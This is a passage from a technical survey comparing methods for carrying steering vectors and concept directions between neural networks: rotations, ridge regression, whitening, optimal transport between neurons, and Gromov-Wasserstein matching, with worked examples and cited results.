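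Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs gave correlations no higher than zero, so the result depends on matching the right words. A ridge map between the final-layer vectors u, which leaves out the Jacobian, reached only 0.68, so the layers in between contribute to the agreement. With vectors made from ordinary hidden states, the rotation reached 0.81 and the ridge map 0.89, a gap of similar size.

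A vector for one word is narrower than most concept directions, but Murphy and Brostow also transferred vectors for seven personality traits between four instruction-tuned models of 8B to 14B parameters. They fitted a rotation on hidden states for 6,000 words, excluding words for the traits. The rotated vectors shifted every testable trait in the right direction, with 57% of the native effect on average (95% interval 38 to 78%).

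### Why the two comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Murphy and Brostow counted how often steering made the intended word the most likely one. By that measure, the rotation beat ridge by 95.5% to 91.7% in the middle layers, and in late layers it matched or beat ridge in 49 of the 56 pairs. Ridge does better only on side effects, which Puri and colleagues did not measure. But this explains only why the rotation comes out ahead in one study, not why regression did hardly better than chance.

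Regularisation is a more likely reason. Murphy and Brostow chose ridge's penalty λ by cross-validation, while Puri and colleagues fitted their regression without a penalty. They also tried the covariance matrix YᵀX as a map, which is what ridge regression gives, up to scale, when λ becomes very large. When they steered five Llama layers at once, the rotation scored 85, the covariance map 36 and the regression 7. At layer 12 alone, the covariance map slightly beat the rotation. Puri and colleagues therefore tested ridge regression with no penalty and, in effect, with an infinite one. A moderate penalty might have done much better, but neither study tried one on these features.

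Regression got worse as Puri and colleagues added sentences, so a shortage of data is not the explanation. The table shows their results for layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama.

| Sentences in the fit | Neuron retrieval, regression | Neuron retrieval, rotation | Average precision, regression | Average precision, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
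| 50,000 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 250,000 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The two methods tie on retrieval with 10,000 sentences. The contrast between 0.97 and 0.03 appears only at the largest sample, which has about 30 sentences per feature, normally enough for a stable regression. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared the same methods on three pairs of face-recognition networks of width 512, with roughly 7 to 70 images per coordinate. On the smallest dataset, the rotation identified more faces for one pair, and unpenalised regression identified more for the other two. On the two larger datasets, the methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

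The failure may instead come from using sparse-autoencoder features as predictors. Most of them are zero for most sentences, and related ones tend to switch on together. Suppose a feature for chess and a feature for chess openings nearly always appear together, and together they move the target state by u. Regression can assign u/2 to each, or 5u to one and −4u to the other, and predict the target states for whole sentences almost equally well, but in the second case the direction for a single feature is badly wrong. A matrix with orthonormal rows can't produce such values, because the vector it assigns to any one feature has length at most 1.

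This explanation could also account for the decline with more data. A larger sample includes more features that appear only a few times, and regression gives each of them its own poorly determined coefficients. Rounding errors could have a similar effect. Both are inferences that neither study tested.

Puri and colleagues also use the maps in a way that puts regression at a disadvantage. Ranking sentences by how strongly a feature is present is a probe task, but they map the feature with the steering rule. The steering and probe rules agree for a rotation but can give different directions under regression. They also rescale every row of M to length 1 before using it, which has no effect on a rotation, whose rows already have that length, but changes the direction of the mapped vector under regression. Murphy and Brostow avoid both problems because they fit their maps on word vectors and use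 them only on other word vectors.

The choice of pooling method matters much less. When Puri and colleagues averaged over tokens instead of taking the maximum, the rotation's average precision on layer 19 of Llama fell from 0.49 to 0.44, and regression's fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The rotation also still scored higher than regression in the two other models they checked.

Their results are therefore good evidence that a rotation works without tuning, even on features where unpenalised regression fails, but weak evidence that it would beat a free linear map with a well-chosen penalty.

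### Evidence on models of different sizes

The two models in each of Murphy and Brostow's 56 pairs match in size, so the results show that a rotation can connect different families but not that it can connect a 1B model to a 13B one. Their tests with vision models involve much larger size differences.

In one of these tests, they mapped vectors from four language models of 8B to 13B parameters into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. They added the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to the hidden states for a photo of a dog, at a point where those states have only 1,024 coordinates. The model then usually reported an elephant. Over 24 such pairs of objects, the model named the new object in 87% of tests with the rotation, 84% with ridge regression, and 99% with its own vectors.

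These figures use a separately tuned strength for each map. At the strength tuned for ridge, ridge scored 85% and the rotation 72%, while ridge got worse at the higher strength tuned for the rotation, so the comparison depends on the strength chosen. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) shows the same dependence for transfer of numerical information between text and images. A rotation alone recovered 72% of the effect, a rotation with one overall scale factor 91%, and an unrestricted linear map 96%. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) transfers a direction from language models to image generators. It uses the map only to set the vector's direction, and sets the length from the ratio of typical hidden-state lengths in the two models.

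Murphy and Brostow's results for the larger versions of Qwen3-VL don't test the rotation. In their main text, they attribute success rates of 84%, 77% and 77% in the 2B, 4B and 8B versions to rotations. But in their supplement, they say that these rates came from ridge regression and that they ran rotations only on the 2B version.

They also mapped vectors into SDXL, an image generator whose two text encoders have widths of 768 and 1,280. With vectors from language models of 7B to 32B parameters, the rotation made SDXL generate the intended object instead of the one in the prompt in 55% of images. Ridge regression did so in 66%, and SDXL's own vectors did so in 89%.

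The widest range of sizes comes from experiments with image classifiers trained without text. The language models had 160 million to 32 billion parameters, and the classifiers had 5.7 million to 632 million. Ridge maps into the classifiers had nearly the same effect whatever the size of the language model. The rotation achieved 84 to 85% of ridge's effect, but ridge reached only 27% of the native effect in the classifiers and 23% in the language models. Removing the rotation constraint would therefore leave most of the loss in place.

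All these tests change the kind of input as well as the size, so they don't establish that a rotation works from a small language model to a large one. Puri and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. Their average precision was 0.36 in GPT-2, 0.39 to 0.42 in Qwen models of 0.5B to 3B, and 0.49 in the 8B Ministral, so mapping from the 2B Gemma into a larger model did not lower precision. The layer mattered about as much as the model, since scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.49 across the layers of a single Llama model.

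*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) tests size more directly, within one family. It uses a rotation with one scale factor to predict the vectors for 171 emotions in one model from those in another, fitting the map on four fifths of the emotions each time. From the 2B base model to the 27B one, the predicted vector for every held-out emotion was closer to that emotion's actual vector than to any of the other 170, with a median cosine of 0.972. This is strong evidence that the emotion vectors keep their arrangement across a thirteenfold increase in parameters. But each fit uses only about 137 related vectors, so it tests a small part of the space, and an accurately predicted vector may not steer the model equally well.

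### Whiten, rotate and recolour

Between a rotation and a free linear map lies a method that stretches each model's space using that model's own data. It first divides out the source model's variances so that its vectors spread equally in every direction, which is called whitening. It then applies a rotation and finally recolours the result, giving it the target model's variances. For source model A and target model B, the map is

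W = C_B^½ R C_A^−½

where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the two models' vectors and R is the Procrustes rotation between the whitened vectors. Murphy and Brostow don't use the measured covariance S directly, because whitening would greatly magnify directions that hardly vary. Instead they use

C = (1 − η)S + ηs²I

where s² is the average variance per coordinate. At η = 1 the method reduces to a plain rotation with a scale factor. They choose η by testing on words left out of the fit.

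| Test | Rotation | Whiten, rotate, recolour | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, middle layers (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Side effects, late layers (correlation) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B names the new object, equal strength | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 60% | 66% |

The method closes more than 80% of the gap between the rotation and ridge for transfers between language models, but less than half of it for SDXL. Removing each model's ten most extreme directions made the rotation slightly worse, so a few unusually large coordinates don't explain the gap.

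Murphy and Brostow conclude that ridge's advantage comes from rescaling along each model's own axes and not from shear, a distortion that slants the space. The claim about rescaling is well supported for language models. Each model's covariance, which can be measured without paired inputs, contains most of the information that the plain rotation lacks.

The test can't rule out shear, however. Suppose the models have equal width and an invertible matrix M, with or without shear, converts the source vectors exactly into the target vectors. Then S_B = M S_A Mᵀ. With η = 0 the matrix

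R = S_B^−½ M S_A^½

is a rotation, because RRᵀ = S_B^−½ M S_A Mᵀ S_B^−½ = I. Substituting it into the formula for W gives back M. Full whitening can therefore reproduce any invertible linear map exactly, and partial whitening can reproduce some of a shear. A good result shows that the covariances reveal the distortion, not that the distortion has a particular form.

### Normalisation fixes the angles within one model

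The theorem on linear identifiability allows two models with identical outputs to differ by any invertible linear map, so it gives no reason to expect a rotation. But the theorem ignores the architecture. In most current language models, each layer rescales the hidden state before reading it. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

n(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

where d is the width. It keeps the direction of h and gives every hidden state the same length.

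Murphy and Brostow use this step to show that the angles within a model are not arbitrary. Suppose someone replaces every hidden state h with Mh and tries to compensate by changing the weights that read it. This works only if some matrix T satisfies n(Mh) = T n(h) for every h. Writing out the normalisation and rearranging gives

M⁻¹T h = (‖h‖/‖Mh‖) h

The matrix M⁻¹T therefore only rescales each vector. A linear map that rescales every vector must scale them all by the same factor, so ‖Mh‖ is a fixed multiple of ‖h‖ and M is a rotation, up to uniform scaling.

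Suppose instead that M stretches the space by tripling the first of two coordinates. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so they are unchanged after normalisation, and T would have to be the identity. But (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), which still differs from (1, 1) after normalisation, so no matrix T can compensate for M. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, which allows one further change along the direction (1, …, 1), but this doesn't affect Murphy and Brostow's word vectors because their coordinates sum to zero.

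The argument applies to one model at a time. One model could place its vectors for "dog" and "puppy" 20 degrees apart and another 60 degrees apart. Normalisation would fix the angle within each model, but no rotation could map one pair of vectors onto the other. A rotation can relate the two models exactly only if their Gram matrices agree up to scale, which normalisation does not ensure.

Murphy and Brostow trained small image classifiers with each normalisation layer replaced by a function that acts on every coordinate separately. The share of ridge regression's effect that the rotation achieved did not fall. This doesn't settle whether normalisation matters, because the replacement also allows only rotations up to scale, and very few of them.

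The results from their video classifiers are a better reason to doubt that normalisation is essential. One classifier is a convolutional network whose activation function does not fix the scale of each channel, so the angles in its activation space are partly arbitrary. Across 30 directed pairs from six families, including that network, the rotation still achieved 98% of ridge's steering effect.

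Murphy and Brostow use the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain why separately trained models have similar angles. If models learn the same relations among concepts, their Gram matrices agree, so a rotation can map one model's vectors onto the other's. They present this explanation as a conjecture and do not test it. The agreement they measured between language models is only partial, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two models' cosines for pairs of held-out words.

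## Optimal transport between individual neurons

Rotations and unconstrained linear maps can compute each target coordinate from a mixture of all the source coordinates. Neuron matching is stricter because it assumes that a neuron (a single coordinate of a layer) responds to inputs in much the same way as one neuron, or a few, in the other model. If the two layers have the same width, matching pairs each neuron with one in the other layer. If the widths differ, some neurons must share a match, and optimal transport finds the assignment that minimizes the overall dissimilarity between matched neurons.

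### Masses, costs and couplings

Optimal transport starts from two collections of items. Each item has a mass, and the masses in each collection add up to 1. The entry Cᵢⱼ of a table C is the cost of moving one unit of mass from item i in the first collection to item j in the second. A coupling P is a non-negative table in which Pᵢⱼ is the amount of mass moved from i to j. All the mass has to leave the first collection and fill the second, so row i sums to the mass of i and column j sums to the mass of j. The optimal coupling minimizes the total cost, Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ.

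The objective and the constraints are linear in the entries of P, so this is a linear programme that standard solvers can solve exactly. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives the computing time as about n³ log n for two layers of n neurons.

Matching neurons requires paired inputs. Each neuron's activations on those inputs form one column of the matrix X or Y. Neuron matching treats each of these columns as a point, whereas Procrustes has one point per input. The transport cost of matching two neurons is the squared distance between their columns. Transport can also match the inputs themselves, as the next section explains.

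Suppose model A has two neurons, model B has three, and both models process the same four inputs.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₂ | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| b₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Neurons in the same layer get equal masses, so those in A have ½ each and those in B have ⅓ each. Matching a₁ costs 0 with b₁, 1 with b₂ and 4 with b₃, and for a₂ the costs run the other way. The optimal coupling is

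| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ⅓ | ⅙ | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | ⅙ | ⅓ |

Mass from neuron a₁ fills its exact copy b₁, and the remaining ⅙ goes to b₂. The total transport cost is ⅓, compared with 5/3 for spreading the mass evenly over the table.

### Sinkhorn's alternating rescaling

Exact solutions become slow for layers with thousands of neurons. A common approximation adds a term that favours spreading the mass out:

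minimise Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The second sum is the negative of the coupling's entropy, and ε sets its weight. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the row and column sums, gives

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε)

Only one scaling factor per row and one per column remain unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows of K to their required sums, then the columns. Rescaling the columns changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the sums are correct.

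In the example with ε = 1, the first row of K is (1, 0.37, 0.02). Scaling each row to sum to ½ changes the first row to (0.361, 0.133, 0.007), and then scaling each column to sum to ⅓ changes it to (0.327, 0.167, 0.006). The second row is its mirror image. The rows and columns now have the right sums, so this symmetrical table needs only one round of scaling, though most tables need many.

The approximation spreads each neuron's weight more evenly across its possible matches. With ε = 10 the first row becomes (0.200, 0.167, 0.134), and as ε grows every entry approaches ⅙. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, note that this smoothing can be harmful when the correct matching is a permutation. They use a variant that still relies on Sinkhorn steps but converges to the exact optimum.

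### The soft matching distance

Khosla and Williams use the optimal cost to measure how different two layers are. For layers with N_A and N_B neurons, they define the soft matching distance as

d = √( min_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² )

where the rows of P sum to 1/N_A and the columns to 1/N_B. If the columns of activations are centred and scaled to length 1, then aᵢ·bⱼ is the correlation between two neurons. The coupling that minimises the distance then also maximises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ, the average correlation between matched neurons, which they call the soft matching score.

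When the widths are equal, some one-to-one pairing of neurons is an optimal coupling. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any square non-negative table whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and 0 elsewhere. The transport objective is linear, so its value for the table is the same weighted average of its values for the permutations. At least one of those permutations therefore has a value no higher than the table's, so splitting a neuron's mass among several neurons can't lower the minimum.

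Khosla and Williams show that matching every neuron to its most similar partner is misleading when the widths differ and partners can be reused. In their example, two layers of three neurons are uncorrelated with each other, and a third layer of six neurons contains copies of both. Each small layer matches the large one perfectly, and any sufficiently wide layer would look similar to everything. Soft matching gives a score of 0.5 between either small layer and the large one, because half of the large layer's neurons have no counterpart in the small layer being compared.

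But soft matching still has to find partners for that half. This is a problem for transfer to a larger model, which may have neurons unlike any in the smaller one. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, let a chosen fraction of the mass stay unmatched. In one simulation, they compared a reference layer of 100 neurons with two candidates. The first contained all 100 neurons plus 60 of pure noise, and the second had 100 neurons, of which 80 matched. Ordinary soft matching ranked the second candidate higher, by 0.415 to 0.339, while partial matching ranked the first higher, by 0.715 to 0.645. They choose the fraction by finding a bend in the curve of transport cost against unmatched mass, and they warn that this fails when the curve is smooth.

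Earlier work used neuron transport to combine or train networks rather than compare them. For model fusion, Singh and Jaggi (2020) matched the neurons of separately trained networks to combine the networks into one. Li and colleagues added the transport cost to the training loss to keep a network's neurons close to those of a reference network. When they fine-tuned an image classifier on five new tasks, this raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 84.7%. Keeping each neuron close to the same neuron before fine-tuning, without transport, already gave 84.0%, perhaps because neurons rarely swap roles during fine-tuning.

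### Carrying a direction through a coupling

A coupling becomes a map once its columns are turned into weights. Column j gives the amounts of mass that target neuron j receives from each source neuron. Multiplying the column by N_B makes these amounts sum to 1, so the neuron's predicted activation is a weighted average of source activations:

h_B ≈ N_B Pᵀh_A

In the example, the matrix N_B Pᵀ has rows (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). It is exactly right because b₂ is the average of a₁ and a₂. It maps the steering vector (1, −1) to (1, 0, −1).

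The reverse map is h_A ≈ N_A P h_B, so the probe rule sends a probe w to N_A Pᵀw. The steering rule would send the same vector to N_B Pᵀw, which differs only in length. A coupling, like a rotation, therefore gives the same direction for steering and probing. This holds only in the units used for the matching. If the neurons were first scaled to equal variance, converting back to the original units multiplies each entry of a steering vector by the target neuron's standard deviation but divides each entry of a probe by it.

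Averaging distorts directions when the same coupling carries them from B to A. The correct map would copy b₁ and b₃ and ignore b₂, but the coupling must also transport the mass of b₂, so the matrix has rows (⅔, ⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓, ⅔). The vector (1, 0, −1) becomes (⅔, −⅔) instead of (1, −1), which is a third too short. The vector (1, ½, 0), which corresponds to changing a₁ alone, becomes (5/6, 1/6) instead of (1, 0), which is too short and 11 degrees off.

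Averaging preserves what a vector's entries have in common and shrinks the differences between them, and blurring the coupling shrinks them further. With ε = 10, the map from A to B sends (1, 0) to about (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) instead of (1, ½, 0). A uniform coupling sends every direction to a multiple of (1, 1, 1) or to zero, so the concept is lost.

The weights also can't be negative. If a target neuron is high exactly when a source neuron is low, the correct weight is −1, but the coupling has to match both with other neurons. One remedy is to allow sign flips, as *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) does when it matches coordinates by permutation. Even a signed pairing can't represent a neuron that computes the difference between two others.

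### When neurons mix the same information differently

Suppose A has two uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, and B's neurons are their sum and difference, divided by √2:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

B's neurons are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and the two layers contain exactly the same information. The correlations between their neurons are

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
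| a₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives an average correlation of zero. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 0.71, so this is the best matching, and it sends a direction (p, q) to (q, p). The true image is ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2). The inner product of these two vectors is (p² + q²)/√2, and both have the same length as (p, q), so their cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71, for any p and q. Every transferred direction is therefore 45 degrees off, and more data would not reduce the error. Procrustes recovers the map exactly because B's states are a rotation of A's (including a reflection in this case).

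The error grows as neurons mix more features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by using each neuron for several features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best correlations are multiplied by 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.10 for a hundred. If two layers of equal width are related by a rotation, and the neurons in each are uncorrelated with equal variance, the matching score equals the average cosine, over random directions, between a transferred direction and its true image.

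Neuron matching assumes that single neurons correspond across the two models, while a rotation assumes only that the spaces those neurons span have the same geometry. Because of its stronger assumption, matching can need much less data. If one layer is an exact reordering of another, a single input on which all the neurons have different activations is enough to identify the order, whereas fitting a rotation takes more inputs than the layer has neurons. With noisy activations, matching needs enough inputs for each neuron's correlation with its correct partner to exceed its correlations with other neurons.

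### Where single neurons could correspond

Khosla and Williams suggest that non-linear functions applied to each neuron separately give the axes of a layer a special role. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Reordering the neurons gives the same result whether it happens before or after ReLU, but for a rotation the order can matter. For example, the quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) takes the state (1, −1) to (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the turn sends to (0, 1). Adjusting the weights of the layers around a ReLU can therefore compensate for reordering its neurons but not, in general, for rotating them.

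Like the argument about normalisation, this one shows only that the axes are fixed within one network. Another network could still divide the same features differently among its neurons. The argument makes neuron matching plausible in convolutional networks and in the hidden layers inside a transformer's blocks, where such functions act on each neuron.

The residual stream, where people usually steer language models, has no such function, so nothing in the architecture gives two models the same axes there. Adam tends to favour individual coordinates, but this doesn't make those coordinates match between models either.

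Sparse-autoencoder features suit optimal transport better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream do. Training an autoencoder to use few features at a time favours particular directions, and its feature activations are usually non-negative, so the coupling's lack of negative weights matters less. To transfer a concept, one would write it as a weighted sum of source features, use the coupling to map those weights to target features, and take the weighted sum of the target autoencoder's decoder directions.

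### Do neurons match better than random axes?

A matching score is hard to interpret alone, because the best pairing of unrelated axes still gives some correlation. Khosla and Williams therefore compare it with the score after randomly rotating one network's activations. If the neurons' own axes are arbitrary, the rotation should not change the score.

They tested convolutional image classifiers that differed in their random seed, their architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or their training images. As they gradually increased the rotation, the score fell in both early and late layers. The comparison between architectures is the closest of the three to transfer between models of different sizes, because it needs soft matching to handle unequal widths.

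In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) ran the same kind of test on every convolutional layer of four architectures. Each comparison used two networks that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across layers.

| Network and training images | Own axes | Rotated axes | Advantage of own axes |
|---|---|---|---|
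| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
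| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

They describe the last column as the drop caused by rotation. A score can't drop by 202% of itself, so the percentages are presumably relative to the rotated score. If so, the neurons' own axes scored up to three times as high. Only ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 had a layer where rotation helped, and only slightly. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla found that rotation also lowered the score in ResNet18 when they kept only the best-matched neurons. When they generated the image that most excites each neuron, well-matched pairs gave nearly identical images and poorly matched pairs gave different ones.

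This is strong evidence that convolutional networks share axes to some extent, but it doesn't make matching a good way to transfer directions. The rotated scores also reach 0.83, probably because neurons in the same layer are correlated, so much of a high score may be unrelated to single neurons. Agreement is also lower in deeper layers, where one would expect to find abstract concepts. Rotations scored higher than matching throughout, and nearly as high as unconstrained linear maps.

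The advantage of the neurons' own axes disappears in vision transformers. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared the hidden states of the class token, an extra token whose final state the model uses to classify the image. They found no reliable difference between the neurons' own axes and rotated ones at any layer. These states belong to the residual stream, where the argument about non-linear functions predicts no such difference. The networks again differed only in their seed, and a change of size is unlikely to make the axes agree better.

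There is less evidence for language models. In Pythia-160m models trained from different seeds, matching scored lower than rotation, which scored close to an unconstrained linear map. No test with rotated axes is reported for these models, so we can't tell from the scores whether single coordinates correspond better than chance.

Longon and colleagues tested whether sparse-autoencoder features match better than neurons. They first trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their seed, yet they mixed their shared features in different ways. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder features raised the soft matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had kept few of the same features.

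Longon and colleagues then repeated the comparison on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In a vision transformer, features matched better than neurons in both layers tested. In ResNet50, features matched better in a deep layer but worse in a middle layer. The researchers attribute the difference to depth, since deeper layers should contain more features in superposition. The architecture may also contribute. The transformer activations come from the output of a block, where no function acts on each coordinate separately, so there was less reason to expect the neurons to match.

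The improvement may not come entirely from separating mixed features, because an autoencoder can also create features that the network doesn't use, as they acknowledge. With ridge regression instead of matching, predicting one network's features from the other's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because both autoencoders add reconstruction errors. Predicting the target's neurons from the source's features generally worked better than either. A direction written in source features may therefore transfer better through an unconstrained linear map to the target's neurons than through a coupling between the two autoencoders' features. However, none of these experiments transferred a concept direction.

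## Gromov-Wasserstein: matching spaces without paired inputs

Rotations, free linear maps and neuron matching all need paired inputs. Pairs are usually easy to get for two language models, since anyone with access to both can run them on the same texts. They are harder to get when only stored hidden states remain from one model, or when one model takes text and the other takes images. Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) transport matches two sets of hidden states without pairs by comparing the distances within each set. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "airplane" in one model, their matches in the other model should be arranged similarly.

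### Comparing distances with distances

Ordinary transport needs a cost for matching source item i to target item j. The distance between their hidden states can't be that cost, because the two models don't share coordinates. Mémoli (2011) proposed comparing pairs of items instead. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, applied this idea to matching words across languages. The problem is to find the coupling P that minimises

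Σᵢₖ Σⱼₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² PᵢⱼPₖₗ

Here Dᵢₖ is the distance between source points i and k, and D′ⱼₗ is the distance between target points j and l. The squared term measures how much the distance changes when i is matched to j and k to l. The product PᵢⱼPₖₗ weights that change by the mass the coupling P puts on both matches. As in ordinary transport, each row and column of P must sum to the mass of its point, and points in the same set usually have equal mass.

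Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) explain in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* that the minimum is zero exactly when some distance-preserving map carries one set onto the other. For centred hidden states, a perfect rotation requires equal Gram matrices, and this condition is the same except that the rows may come in any order. GW therefore assumes as much about the geometry as Procrustes does. It also requires that the two sets cover the same content in the same proportions and that no wrong matching fits as well as the right one.

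Distances never agree exactly between real models, but the right matching only has to give a smaller total mismatch in distances than every wrong one. One can then fit any kind of map to the matched points, including an unconstrained linear map.

The scale of the distances also matters. Hidden states can be thousands of times longer in one model than in another, so one has to normalise the distances first, for example by dividing each table by its mean. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola got consistently better results with cosine distance, which ignores length.

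### Alternating between costs and couplings

The GW objective multiplies the coupling by itself, so it is not a linear programme. The standard algorithm, from Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon (2016), holds one copy of the coupling fixed. What remains is an ordinary transport problem with the cost

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Pₖₗ

Gᵢⱼ is the average mismatch from sending i to j if all the other points go where the current coupling sends them. The algorithm computes G from the current coupling, runs Sinkhorn's rescaling on exp(−Gᵢⱼ/ε) to get a new coupling, and repeats until the coupling stops changing.

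For example, put three source points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and three target points at 0, 2 and 3. The target is a mirror image of the source, so the right matching sends 0 to 3, 1 to 2 and 3 to 0. Starting from a uniform coupling, the first cost table is

| | Target 0 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 0 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 3.11 |
| Source 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Source 3 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.22 |

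The cheapest one-to-one matching in this table is the right one, with a total of 7.56, but the next best costs 7.78, so the margin is small. A uniform coupling contains no information about which points correspond, so the first round can only use how far each point lies from the others overall. It pairs central points with central points and outlying ones with outlying ones. If ε is small enough for the algorithm to settle on the cheapest matching, the second cost table is much clearer:

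| | Target 0 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 0 | 6.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Source 3 | 0 | 4 | 6.33 |

The right matches now cost nothing, so the next round keeps them and the algorithm stops.

With n points on each side, computing G directly takes about n⁴ operations per round. Expanding the square reduces this to about n³, because two of the three terms depend only on the fixed masses and the third is the matrix product −2DPD′. The algorithm must still store several n × n tables. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could match at most 20,000 words at a time on a personal computer.

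### Local minima

If both sides have the same number of points and only one-to-one matchings are allowed, GW becomes the quadratic assignment problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The alternating method can stop at a wrong matching that no small change improves.

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) measured how much this matters by matching ten kinds of object, using average image vectors from the vision model DINOv2 and average text vectors from a language model. Ten items have only about 3.6 million possible matchings, so the researchers could check every one and find the true minimum.

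| Method | Average GW cost | Correct matches | Reached the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.81 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Entropic GW | 1.31 | 33.5% | 0% |
| FAQ, another local method | 0.55 | 38.0% | 0% |
| Exact solver (Gurobi) | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |

The lowest-cost matching was the correct one, but the entropic algorithm never found it. FAQ removed most of the excess cost but still got most of the matches wrong. A low GW cost is therefore weak evidence of a good matching unless it is known to be the lowest possible. Exact solvers don't scale to thousands of hidden states. In a larger test, Gurobi returned no solution within 90 minutes for problems with more than 40 items, and the researchers' own solver reached proven minima only for problems with up to 40 items.

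The usual remedy, which requires no labels, is to run the algorithm from many starting couplings and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, found that this came close to the best solution on a set of assignment problems from logistics.

Faster solvers can be run from more starting points in the same time. For a class of distances that includes ordinary and squared Euclidean distance, Houry and colleagues show that GW is equivalent to searching for a linear map and a coupling together. Their solver alternates between fixing the map to find the coupling by ordinary transport and fixing the coupling to compute the best map directly from the matched points. The objective falls at every step, whereas for other distances the standard algorithm can oscillate between couplings without converging.

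The new solver also never stores an n × n table. On a laptop, its fastest version matched 10,000 points in 5 seconds, while the standard algorithm took 426 seconds. It matched 177,000 points in about six minutes, while the standard algorithm ran out of memory at 25,000. But these points came from three-dimensional shapes, and the solver used only about 20 coordinates for each. Hidden states with thousands of coordinates would take longer or need compressing, which could discard a concept that explains little of the variance. To save computation, Wang and Goldfeld (2023), in *Neural Entropic Optimal Transport and Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment*, train a neural network on small batches instead of running Sinkhorn on the whole dataset. Neither approach is guaranteed to find the best matching.

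### Partial, unbalanced and fused variants

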